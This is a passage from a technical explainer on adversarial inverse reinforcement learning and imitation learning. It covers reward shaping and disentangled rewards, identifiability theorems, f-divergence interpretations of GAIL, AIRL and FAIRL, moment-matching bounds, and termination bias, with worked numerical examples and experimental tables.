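because $D$ must equal $\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$. (The learner's reward is then $\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$, which links AIRL to reverse KL, as the next section explains.) When the learner matches the expert, the second term vanishes and $f$ is the log of the expert's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal expert,

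$$\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

This difference is the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much the action is worth compared with the soft value of the state. It includes everything the expert expects to gain later, so it depends on which states each action leads to.

An agent trained in the original environment with the advantage as its reward reproduces the expert's policy. If the environment changes, this reward is still highest for the expert's old actions, even if they now lead to different states. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics, the rules that determine the next state.

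### Reward shaping

The advantage is one member of a large family of rewards that all explain the same behaviour. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, called a *potential*. *Reward shaping* replaces $r$ with

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the optimal policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for ordinary optimal policies, and Gleave and Toyer extend the proof to soft-optimal ones. The advantage is the true reward shaped using the soft value $V$ as the potential, at least when transitions are deterministic.

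Shaping can do damage when the environment changes. Suppose an agent in $s_0$ can take action $a$, which leads to $s_1$, or action $b$, which leads to $s_2$. It spends one step in the state it reaches, and then the episode ends. The true reward is 1 for the step in $s_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma=0.9$. Shaping gives $s_1$ a potential of $-10$ and every other state a potential of 0. Taking $a$ then earns $0.9\times(-10)=-9$, and the step in $s_1$ earns $+10$.

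If the learned reward is a table indexed by state and action, it records the $-9$ as a penalty for action $a$. The penalty stays with $a$ even if someone later swaps the effects of the two actions.

| Environment and choice | True return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Training: $a$, to $s_1$ | 0 | $-9+0.9\times10=0$ |
| Training: $b$, to $s_2$ | 0.9 | $0+0.9\times1=0.9$ |
| Swapped: $a$, to $s_2$ | 0.9 | $-9+0.9\times1=-8.1$ |
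| Swapped: $b$, to $s_1$ | 0 | $0+0.9\times10=9$ |

In training, $s_2$ is better under both rewards. After the swap, $s_1$ is much better under the shaped reward. The advantage also fails, but less severely. The soft-optimal expert picks $b$ with probability $e^{0.9}/(1+e^{0.9})\approx0.71$, so $f$ is $-0.34$ for $b$ and $-1.24$ for $a$. A new agent trained on $f$ after the swap picks $b$ 71% of the time, as the expert did, and each time ends up in the wrong state.

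### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in some class. They prove two theorems about such rewards, and both assume that the true reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state.

Their sufficiency theorem says that if the learned reward $r'(s)$ also depends only on the state, and produces the expert's policy in training, then it is disentangled for all dynamics. The environment must also meet a condition on how its states connect. The proof is short when actions have certain outcomes. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by shaping on the transitions that are possible, so

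$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so all the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step must have the same potential. If this chain of equalities extends to every state, $\Phi$ is constant, and $r'$ equals $r$ plus a constant.

The chain reaches every state if the environment is *decomposable*, meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

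Gleave and Toyer give an example that violates this condition: a grid, coloured like a checkerboard, in which every action moves the agent to an adjacent cell. The agent always alternates between white and black cells, so no white cell is linked to a black one. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1 from that of every black cell changes the return by an amount that depends only on the colour of the starting cell. An agent that starts on a white cell gains 0.9 and then loses $0.9\times1$ at the next step, so the changes cancel on every route. An agent that starts on a black cell loses 1 in total on every route. Demonstrations on this grid therefore cannot reveal the change. But if a later version of the grid allows the agent to stay still, it can remain on a white cell and collect the extra 0.9 at every step. Allowing it to stay still during training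 would have linked all the cells and prevented the problem.

The converse theorem is that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards of the form $r'(s,a)$, because in an environment where actions have no effect on the next state, a state-only true reward makes all actions equally good, while $r'$ still favours whichever action it scores highest. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that may also depend on the next state, and in that form it is false. Shaping attached to the next state depends on where the agent actually arrives, and by Gleave and Toyer's theorem it leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics. In the swapped example, a penalty for arriving in $s_1$ would have applied to action $b$, and the agent would still have chosen $s_2$.

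### Separating the reward from the shaping

The theorems suggest learning a state-only reward, but a function of the state alone can't serve as $f$, because the expert's log-probabilities differ between actions. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a potential that absorbs the shaping. After training, the user discards $h$ and trains new agents on $g$.

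If actions have certain outcomes and the learner matches the expert, then

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

for every possible transition. By the same chain of equalities, decomposability forces $h-V$ to be a constant $c$, and then $g=r+(1-\gamma)c$. AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, and $h$ recovers the soft value function.

The split fixes the problem in the example with two end states. Each end state allows only one action, so $f=0$ there. Nothing follows an end state, so $g(s_1)=h(s_1)$ and $g(s_2)=h(s_2)$. In $s_0$, the values of $f$ for the two transitions differ by $-0.34-(-1.24)=0.9$, and this difference must equal $0.9\,[h(s_2)-h(s_1)]$. So $g(s_2)-g(s_1)=1$, the true difference, and a new agent trained on $g$ prefers $s_2$ whichever action leads there. The value of $g(s_0)$ remains undetermined because no state leads to $s_0$, but every trajectory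 includes $s_0$ exactly once, so this value doesn't affect any choice.

A constant left over in the recovered reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but if episodes can end early, it distorts behaviour as GAIL's constant reward does. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training data stop before the final resting state, so the discriminator can't learn a reward for that state to offset the constant.

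### The 2017 experiments

Fu and colleagues first used random problems with 16 states and four actions, in which any action in one state earned a reward of 1. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. A version whose $g$ could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage instead. When the transition probabilities were changed, an agent trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

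They then tested transfer in two simulated control tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and for the test they moved the opening in the wall from one side to the other. State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and for the test they disabled and shrank its two front legs. Agents trained on the state-only reward learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on their hind legs. Their average score over five runs was 130.3, compared with $-58.8$ for a policy transferred directly from GAIL. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred, but with much lower performance. In these tasks $g$ was a linear function, so it was less able to overfit than a neural network would have been.

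The third set of experiments measured imitation in an unchanged environment, with 50 demonstrations. GAN-GCL is the trajectory-level GAN of Finn, Christiano and colleagues, which had no published implementation until then.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
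| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL performed almost equally, so the extra structure in the discriminator did little harm to performance. GAN-GCL worked only on Pendulum, because a discriminator that sees whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor training signal. GAN-GCL also failed both transfer tests. The state-only restriction lowered the HalfCheetah score to about half the expert's.

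### Random transitions and action-dependent rewards

The recovery result assumes deterministic transitions, where the current state and action determine the next state. If transitions are random, the target $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ doesn't depend on which next state occurs, but $\gamma h(s')$ does. Gleave and Toyer add that when two actions can lead to the same next state with different probabilities, the decomposed $f$ gives both actions the same score on that transition, even if the expert strongly prefers one of them.

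Fu and colleagues reply that $f$ is then a single-sample estimate of the advantage. If $g=r$ and $h=V$, the estimate is correct on average over next states. But the discriminator is optimal only if $f$ equals $\log\pi_E$ on each transition, so this choice of $g$ and $h$ is no longer optimal.

Replacing $h(s')$ with its average over next states would remove this mismatch, but the reward might still be ambiguous. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state carries 10 more reward than the others. The agent can't influence whether it gets there, so the soft-optimal policy chooses actions uniformly at random, as it would for a constant reward. This environment is decomposable, because any state can lead to any other. The sufficiency theorem therefore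 fails if outcomes are random, although Fu and colleagues state it without excluding random outcomes.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes a similar point with a one-action environment and gives the exact condition. Demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no function of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected next value under every action. The condition fails on the checkerboard, where the colour of the cell is such a function, and under uniformly random transitions, where every function is. In a problem with 16 states and four actions, the condition gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns, so randomly drawn transitions will usually satisfy it. Decomposability is enough only if outcomes are certain, or if each state offers as many sufficiently different actions as it has possible next states.

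The true reward may also depend on actions, for instance if it penalises energy use. A state-only $g$ can't represent this dependence, but letting $g$ depend on actions brings back the shaping ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that the expert's policy fits some state-only reward only if a certain system of linear equations has a solution. The system usually has many more equations than unknowns. If it has no solution, a least-squares fit gives a reward that depends on actions as little as possible.

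### What the proofs assume about training

All these results describe the end of training, when the learner matches the expert and $f$ is optimal. Fu and colleagues also argue that the earlier steps follow the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. Gleave and Toyer prove a restricted version of this claim, in which the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, no discounting, a policy that is already soft-optimal, and an $f$ that is already the advantage for some reward. The algorithm does not force $f$ to keep that form during training, so they offer the result as an intuition for why AIRL often works, not as a proof that it converges. They also could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the simulated robots are decomposable, although Fu and colleagues say that all their own environments are.

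Later experiments often found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reinforcement-learning algorithm causes this, not AIRL's design. They replace decomposability with the condition that $P-I$ has rank $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states and $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states, averaged over the expert's actions. They then draw each row of $P$ uniformly at random from all probability distributions. One singular value of $P-I$ is zero and the others approach 1 as $n$ grows, so the condition holds with high probability.

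This condition is not sufficient, however. For an agent that can only alternate between two states,

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as required. Yet this is the smallest possible checkerboard, and demonstrations on it can't determine the reward. The uniformly random environment passes the test as well. Averaging over the expert's actions discards the comparison between actions, and that comparison is what the original proof relies on. The random model also lets every state lead directly to every other, which is unlike a maze. Zhang and colleagues extend it to a few obstacles, but in their simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers widen.

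Their experiments are more convincing than the theorem. They learned rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh data from the current policy, and then trained new agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data. Across three changes to a maze and two to the ant's legs, this combination performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Using SAC to learn the reward gave poor results. The choice of algorithm may therefore explain at least some of the poor transfer in earlier work.

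### How much demonstrations can determine

Even a perfect algorithm with unlimited data faces a limit. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy with positive probabilities, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its soft value:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The demonstrations reveal $\pi$ but leave $v$ free. With 16 states and four actions, the reward has 64 entries and the policy gives 48 independent numbers, so 16 remain undetermined. AIRL's state-only restriction is one way to remove this freedom.

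Observing a second expert can also remove ambiguity about the reward. Suppose that in the example with two end states, the reward may also depend on the action. An expert with $\gamma=0.9$ picks $b$ 71% of the time if $s_2$ is worth 1, but also if taking $b$ is worth 0.9 and $s_2$ is worth nothing. An expert with the same reward and $\gamma=0.5$ would pick $b$ 62% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so observing both experts distinguishes the two rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, generally determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two discount factors are enough in exactly the environments where one expert would determine a state-only reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability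 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already considered an experimenter who chooses the environments, and found that a small number of environments could remove any ambiguity that further observation can resolve.

A deadline provides similar information. The expert's choice at the last step depends only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on what comes next. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations with a long enough deadline determine the reward up to a constant under three conditions: outcomes are certain, every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, and no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. The checkerboard fails the last condition because all its loops have even length. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is,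 which adds a loop of length 1.

Econometricians study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and recent work in that field fixes part of the reward in advance. If the analyst knows the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing, the formula above gives one equation per state, and these equations determine $v$. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a guide for the econirl software package that draws on 2026 work by Kang and by Rawat and Rust, describes a version of AIRL that fixes rewards in this way. According to the guide, IQ-Learn, which learns $Q$ and computes a reward from it, leaves the shaping ambiguity in place, so the regulariser determines which of the equivalent rewards is recovered.

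Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the changes to a reward that don't affect the data with those that don't affect the result of its intended use. Shaping is harmless for retraining an agent in the same environment, but not for predicting behaviour in a new one.

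These theorems also assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that the analyst knows its discount factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models of expert behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications, and analyses how much error each can tolerate. In the example with two end states, an analyst who assumed $\gamma=0.9$ for an expert whose discount factor was 0.5 would fit the data perfectly with a state-only reward, but would conclude that $s_2$ was worth 0.56 instead of 1.

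## Classifying the methods by the objective they minimise

GAIL and AIRL train their discriminators to the same optimum, $D^*=\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$, but GAIL rewards the learner with $-\log(1-D)$, while AIRL uses $\log D-\log(1-D)$. Both rewards push the learner's occupancy measure towards the expert's, but each corresponds to a different f-divergence between the two.

### From a divergence to a reward

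Let $p$ be the expert's distribution and $q$ the learner's. An *f-divergence* has the form

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_q\big[f(u)\big],\qquad u=p/q,$$

where $u$ is the ratio of the two probabilities at each point and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. If the distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the average is zero. Convexity ensures that it is never negative. The choice of $f$ decides how much each ratio costs: $f(u)=u\log u$ gives forward KL, $f(u)=-\log u$ gives reverse KL, and $f(u)=\frac12|u-1|$ gives *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

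This formula requires the values of $p$ and $q$, and the learner has only samples. The way round this uses the convex conjugate $f^*$ again. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so $f(u)=\max_t[tu-f^*(t)]$. Choosing a separate slope $T(x)$ for each $x$ gives the *variational form*

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\max_T\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[T(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[f^*(T(x))\big].$$

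Both terms are averages, so they can be estimated from samples. The maximum is at $T(x)=f'(p(x)/q(x))$, and a neural network representing $T$ serves as the discriminator. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) both build an imitation algorithm on this formula. The first paper's algorithm, *f-MAX*, alternates between improving $T$ and training the policy on the reward $f^*(T(s,a))$.

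That reward works because the derivative of $D_f$ with respect to $q(x)$ is $f(u)-uf'(u)$, which equals $-f^*(f'(u))$, the negative of the reward. A small policy improvement with $T$ held fixed therefore lowers the divergence. The table gives the rewards for the coin-flipping learner in the two-action example, where $u$ is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Reward at the best $T$ | A | B |
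|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u$ | $u$ | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\log u-1$ | −0.53 | −1.92 |
| Twice Jensen-Shannon | $u\log u-(1+u)\log\frac{1+u}2$ | $\log\frac{1+u}2$ | 0.26 | −0.36 |

All three rewards correctly favour A. The reverse-KL reward is AIRL's reward minus 1, and the Jensen-Shannon reward is GAIL's reward minus $\log2$. These constants make no difference if every episode has the same length, but they matter a great deal if the learner can end an episode early.

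Ghasemipour and colleagues leave forward KL out of f-MAX. They observe that the reward $p/q$ always averages 1 over the learner's own behaviour, and conclude that it gives the policy no signal. The average is indeed 1 here, but the rewards for A and B still differ, and a policy step with those rewards held fixed moves towards A. Their replacement, *FAIRL*, keeps AIRL's discriminator and pays

$$r=\frac pq\,\log\frac qp,$$

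which averages to exactly minus the forward KL. Held fixed, however, this reward points the wrong way: it is $-0.75$ for A and $0.37$ for B. It is highest for pairs that the learner visits $e\approx2.7$ times as often as the expert does. Ghasemipour and colleagues notice the odd shape and suggest that the learner covers the expert's behaviour "from outwards to inwards". FAIRL did well in their experiments, but gradient descent on forward KL is probably not the reason.

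### What each method matches

Methods also differ in which distributions they compare. Whole trajectories contain the most information, and Ke and colleagues prove that reducing them to state-action frequencies never increases an f-divergence. If an expert makes 100 independent 80/20 choices and the learner flips a fair coin each time, the forward KL is 19.3 between trajectories but only 0.193 between average action frequencies.

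The transition probabilities cancel in the forward KL between trajectories, which leaves only the action probabilities in the states the expert visited. This is the behavioural cloning loss multiplied by the number of steps. Cloning therefore minimises a divergence between whole trajectories without a simulator. Its errors still compound, because an average over the expert's trajectories barely constrains the learner's actions in states that only the learner reaches. Reverse KL simplifies in the same way, but it compares actions in the learner's states, so computing it requires an expert who can answer queries.

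| Method | What it matches | Divergence or distance | Environment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Actions, given the expert's states | Forward KL | No |
| DAgger | Actions, given the learner's states | Forward KL | Yes, plus answers from the expert |
| Apprenticeship learning | Features | Largest gap over a class of rewards | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Features | Forward KL, for fitting the reward | Yes |
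| GAIL | State-action occupancy | Jensen-Shannon | Yes |
| AIRL | State-action occupancy | Reverse KL, at the optimal discriminator | Yes |
| FAIRL | State-action occupancy | Forward KL, as the average reward | Yes |
| f-MAX on states | States only | Any suitable f-divergence | Yes |

Papers classify DAgger in two different but compatible ways. Ghasemipour and colleagues list it under forward KL, since it fits the expert's actions by maximum likelihood in states that earlier versions of the learner visited. Ke and colleagues list it under total variation, because DAgger's loss gives an upper bound on the total variation between trajectories. They also point out that this objective barely penalises a learner that drives off the track at once and then does exactly what the expert would do there.

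Matching states alone doesn't require demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote short scripts that sampled target positions, and trained a simulated arm to match them. The arm learned to trace a sine curve on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. Matching states is weaker than imitation, because two policies can visit the same states equally often and still take different actions in them.

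### Forward KL for the reward, reverse KL for the policy

The table lists AIRL under reverse KL. This seems inconsistent, because AIRL is a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits its reward by maximum likelihood, and maximum likelihood minimises forward KL.

The two labels belong to different optimisations. Let $p_E$ be the expert's trajectory distribution, $p_\pi$ the learner's, and $p_\theta$ the one that the maximum-entropy model predicts for reward $r_\theta$. Fitting the reward means solving

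$$\min_\theta\;\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Older algorithms then compute the soft-optimal policy exactly, so the learner's distribution is $p_\theta$ and there is nothing else to minimise. Guided cost learning and its successors have a separate policy that only approximates $p_\theta$, and they train it by solving

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

This second divergence is from the learner to the *model*, and it equals the divergence from the learner to the *expert* only if the model already reproduces the expert.

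AIRL reaches the same result with occupancy measures. When the discriminator is optimal for the current policy, the learner's reward is $\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$. Its average over the learner's behaviour is minus the reverse KL, so Ghasemipour and colleagues classify AIRL as a reverse-KL method. With any other discriminator, the policy step moves towards the soft-optimal policy for the current $f$, however badly $f$ describes the expert. The discriminator minimises a classification loss, whose gradient matches the likelihood gradient only under the conditions in the section on AIRL.

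If the reward and the policy can both represent the expert, every objective here has the same solution. If one of them can't, the solution depends on the direction of the KL divergence, and the relevant direction depends on whether the reward or the policy is too simple.

### Two routes round an obstacle

Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left 49% of the time, passes it on the right 49% of the time, and hits it the remaining 2%. The learner must choose between two policies. The first passes left, passes right and hits the obstacle equally often. The second passes left 96% of the time, passes right 2% of the time and hits the obstacle 2% of the time.

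| Learner (left, middle, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Twice Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | **0.32** | 0.68 | **0.20** |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | **0.58** | 0.35 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform policy, even though that policy hits the obstacle a third of the time, because the one-sided policy almost never takes a route that the expert often takes. Forward KL is called *mode-covering* because minimising it tends to produce policies that cover every common behaviour, or *mode*. Reverse KL is lower for the one-sided policy, so it is *mode-seeking*. Jensen-Shannon, the divergence that GAIL minimises, is lower for the uniform policy here, as forward KL is.

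Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the divergences behind both AIRL and GAIL as more mode-seeking than the one behind cloning, but Ke and colleagues report that GAIL, like cloning, tends to blur modes together. In one of their tests, the expert picks actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never picks $c$. The learner can always pick $a$, always pick $b$, or use a mixture that picks $c$ 44% of the time and splits the rest evenly. Ke and colleagues computed the divergences exactly and found that Jensen-Shannon is lower for the mixture (0.37, in the units of the table above) than for the pure policies (0.43), while reverse KL is lower for the pure policies. The Jensen-Shannon ordering would reverse if the mixture picked $c$ more than half the time. In a second test, on a grid of nine cells with an undesirable centre, minimising reverse KL gave one of the expert's routes, while minimising forward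 KL or Jensen-Shannon gave a policy that went through the centre.

The description by Ghasemipour and colleagues is fair as a comparison with forward KL, which becomes infinite when the policy drops a mode completely, while Jensen-Shannon stays finite. But this doesn't make GAIL mode-seeking in general, and Ke and colleagues themselves say that Jensen-Shannon can be mode-seeking or mode-covering depending on the task and the starting point. Minimising reverse KL doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. If the expert hit the obstacle 4% of the time instead of 2%, reverse KL would be 0.46 for the uniform policy and 0.59 for the one-sided one, so minimising it would also select the uniform policy.

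The policy is too simple in these examples, but the reward can also be too simple. Suppose the three positions are numbered $-1$, 0 and 1, and the reward is the position times a fitted coefficient. The expert's average position is 0, so maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets the coefficient to zero, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward is uniform. This forward-KL fit sends the learner into the obstacle a third of the time, even though the learner could have represented the expert exactly.

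Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with GAIL on simulated robots. The two did about equally well on three tasks, and reverse KL did better on the other three. These results are weak evidence about modes, because the demonstrations came from trained policies with only one way of doing each task. Both algorithms got stuck during training until the experimenters mixed in the true reward, which an imitation learner wouldn't normally have, with a weight of 20%.

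### Does state matching or the direction of KL explain the gain over cloning?

AIRL differs from behavioural cloning by matching the states the expert visits as well as the actions, and by using reverse instead of forward KL. Either difference could explain why AIRL performs better. To separate them, Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL, which is meant to match states using forward KL. If the direction of the KL were responsible for AIRL's advantage, FAIRL should do about as badly as cloning.

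They trained experts with soft actor-critic on four simulated robots and recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories, keeping one step in every 20. Each method ran with three random seeds. The scores below are average returns over 50 test episodes, with each policy taking its most likely action.

| Method (trajectories) | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (4) | −62 | 82 | 1804 | 1435 |
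| AIRL (4) | 8043 | 6024 | 3979 | 3393 |
| FAIRL (4) | 7924 | 6607 | 4297 | 3379 |
| Cloning (32) | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2253 |
| AIRL (32) | 8347 | 5984 | 4433 | 3425 |
| FAIRL (32) | 8302 | 6365 | 4807 | 3428 |
| DAgger (32) | 8418 | 6978 | 4874 | 3460 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, and both far outperformed behavioural cloning. DAgger, which also trains on states the learner reaches, did slightly better than either, though it could query the expert on 8,000 states in each of 200 rounds. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that state matching accounts for most of the gain over cloning. They leave open whether mode-seeking also helps, since testing that would require experts with several distinct ways of doing a task.

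The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't justify their claim that it is conclusive. FAIRL's reward, held fixed during a policy step, doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL, so its success is weaker evidence about forward KL than they assume. AIRL and FAIRL also trained by acting in the simulator, and cloning didn't. The comparison left out GAIL. Cloning's score on Walker fell as the data increased eightfold, which suggests that something other than the objective was limiting it. Keeping only one step in 20 from the demonstrations also makes the task much harder for cloning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories.

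### Letting the reward class define the distance

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods using the apprenticeship-learning objective, the largest imitation gap over a class $\mathcal R$ of rewards. This objective compares averages, called *moments*, whereas an f-divergence compares probabilities. Statisticians call this type of distance an *integral probability metric*. The distance depends on which rewards $\mathcal R$ contains. In the two-action example, the coin-flipper is 0.6 away from the expert if $\mathcal R$ contains every reward between $-1$ and 1, 0.42 away if the reward vector must have length at most 1, and zero away if A and B must have equal rewards. Such distances are easier to estimate from samples than KL divergences, because the objective is linear in the reward and contains no exponentials or density ratios.

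Someone who knows what matters in a task can choose $\mathcal R$ to control whether the learner must reproduce all of the expert's modes. In the obstacle example, suppose $\mathcal R$ contains only a penalty of 1 for a collision and the negative of that penalty. The one-sided learner then matches the expert perfectly, while the uniform learner is 0.31 away. Swamy and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated drone flying through a forest. DAgger averaged the expert's left and right turns and flew into a tree. A version that only had to match how well the expert avoided trees got through.

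They classify the methods mainly by whether the learner matches rewards or *action values*, where the value of an action is the total reward that follows it. The table shows how large the imitation gap can become over $T$ steps if the learner's moments, scaled to be at most about 1, match the expert's to within $\epsilon$ per step.

| What the learner matches | Examples | What it needs | Worst-case gap, up to a constant |
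|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Apprenticeship learning, maximum-entropy IRL, GAIL | Environment | $\epsilon T$ |
| Action values in the expert's states | Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations only | $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Action values in the learner's states | DAgger | Environment and answers from the expert | $\epsilon HT$ |

Compounding error gives cloning the extra factor of $T$. Action values can be as large as $T$, so an error that is small relative to that range can still be a large loss. For example, suppose the learner can fall off a cliff only in the first state, after which it stays at the bottom and loses 1 per step. If $T=100$ and it falls 10% of the time, its average error in the expert's states is 0.001, because it makes no mistakes after the first step. Yet it loses about 10 in total, which is $\epsilon T^2$. A method that matches rewards also compares how often the learner and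 the expert are at the bottom of the cliff, where the average difference is about 0.1 per step.

The constant $H$ measures *recoverability*, which is roughly how many steps the expert would need to recover from the worst single mistake. If $H$ is small, DAgger's bound is nearly as good as the one for matching rewards. In the cliff example, $H$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

Matching rewards has the best guarantee and doesn't require an expert who can be queried during training, but the optimisation is harder. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With four actions and ten steps, a method that matches rewards must search among about a million sequences, while the other methods make ten separate choices between four actions. The bounds also assume that training has come within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium.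 GAIL fits its place in the table less exactly than the other methods do, because its discriminator objective is not an integral probability metric.

### Finite data and imperfect discriminators

All these labels describe what a method would minimise with unlimited data and, for the adversarial methods, a perfect discriminator. But two finite samples of continuous robot states almost never share a point, so an unlimited discriminator would separate them perfectly, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum of $\log2$ however well the learner behaves. Training gives a useful signal only because the discriminator is limited by factors such as its size, its training time and any penalty on steep gradients, and these limits become part of the objective.

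A limited discriminator computes a lower bound on the divergence, so a small value doesn't prove a good match. In the obstacle example, suppose the discriminator's log-odds can only be a linear function of position. The uniform learner and the expert have the same average position, so the best such discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and the learner gets no training signal to stop hitting the obstacle. Ke and colleagues add that reverse KL may require exponentially many samples, because its ideal $T$ is $-q/p$, which has no lower limit where the expert rarely goes.

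Many implementations also compare the expert with something other than the current policy. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* trains its discriminator on stored data from every earlier version of the policy, so it reduces the divergence between the expert and a mixture of past policies. Importance weights could correct for the difference, but Kostrikov and colleagues omit them because they are hard to estimate, and report that the method works well without them. It needs about a tenth as much simulated experience as earlier methods.

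The name of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to performance. In *f-GAIL*'s experiments, AIRL reached 20% of the expert's return on Walker with four trajectories. Ghasemipour and colleagues got AIRL to about 80% of DAgger's score on the same task with the same number of trajectories, but they used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and a gradient penalty. *f-GAIL* learns $f$ during training by looking for the f-divergence that is largest for the current policy, and it outperformed methods with a fixed divergence on all six of its tasks. But doubling $f$ doubles the divergence, so there is no largest one unless something else limits the scale of $f$, and it is hard to say what the learned $f$ measures.

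### How the end of an episode is rewarded

How an implementation handles the end of an episode can matter more than which divergence it minimises. The theory assumes that the process never stops, so a task that ends is modelled by moving the agent to an *absorbing state*, where it stays forever. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation algorithms, notes that many implementations wrongly give these states a value of zero. The sign of the other rewards then biases the learner towards longer or shorter episodes, an effect called *termination bias*. GAIL's positive reward favours long episodes, as noted earlier, while the common alternative $\log D$ is always negative and favours short ones.

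Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. A learner takes the same route but goes back from $s_2$ to $s_1$ once before finishing. A discriminator trained on these two trajectories gives the learner a reward of 0.69 for the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$, 1.10 for the move to the goal, and zero for the move back. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44, so the learner gets a higher return by keeping the detour.

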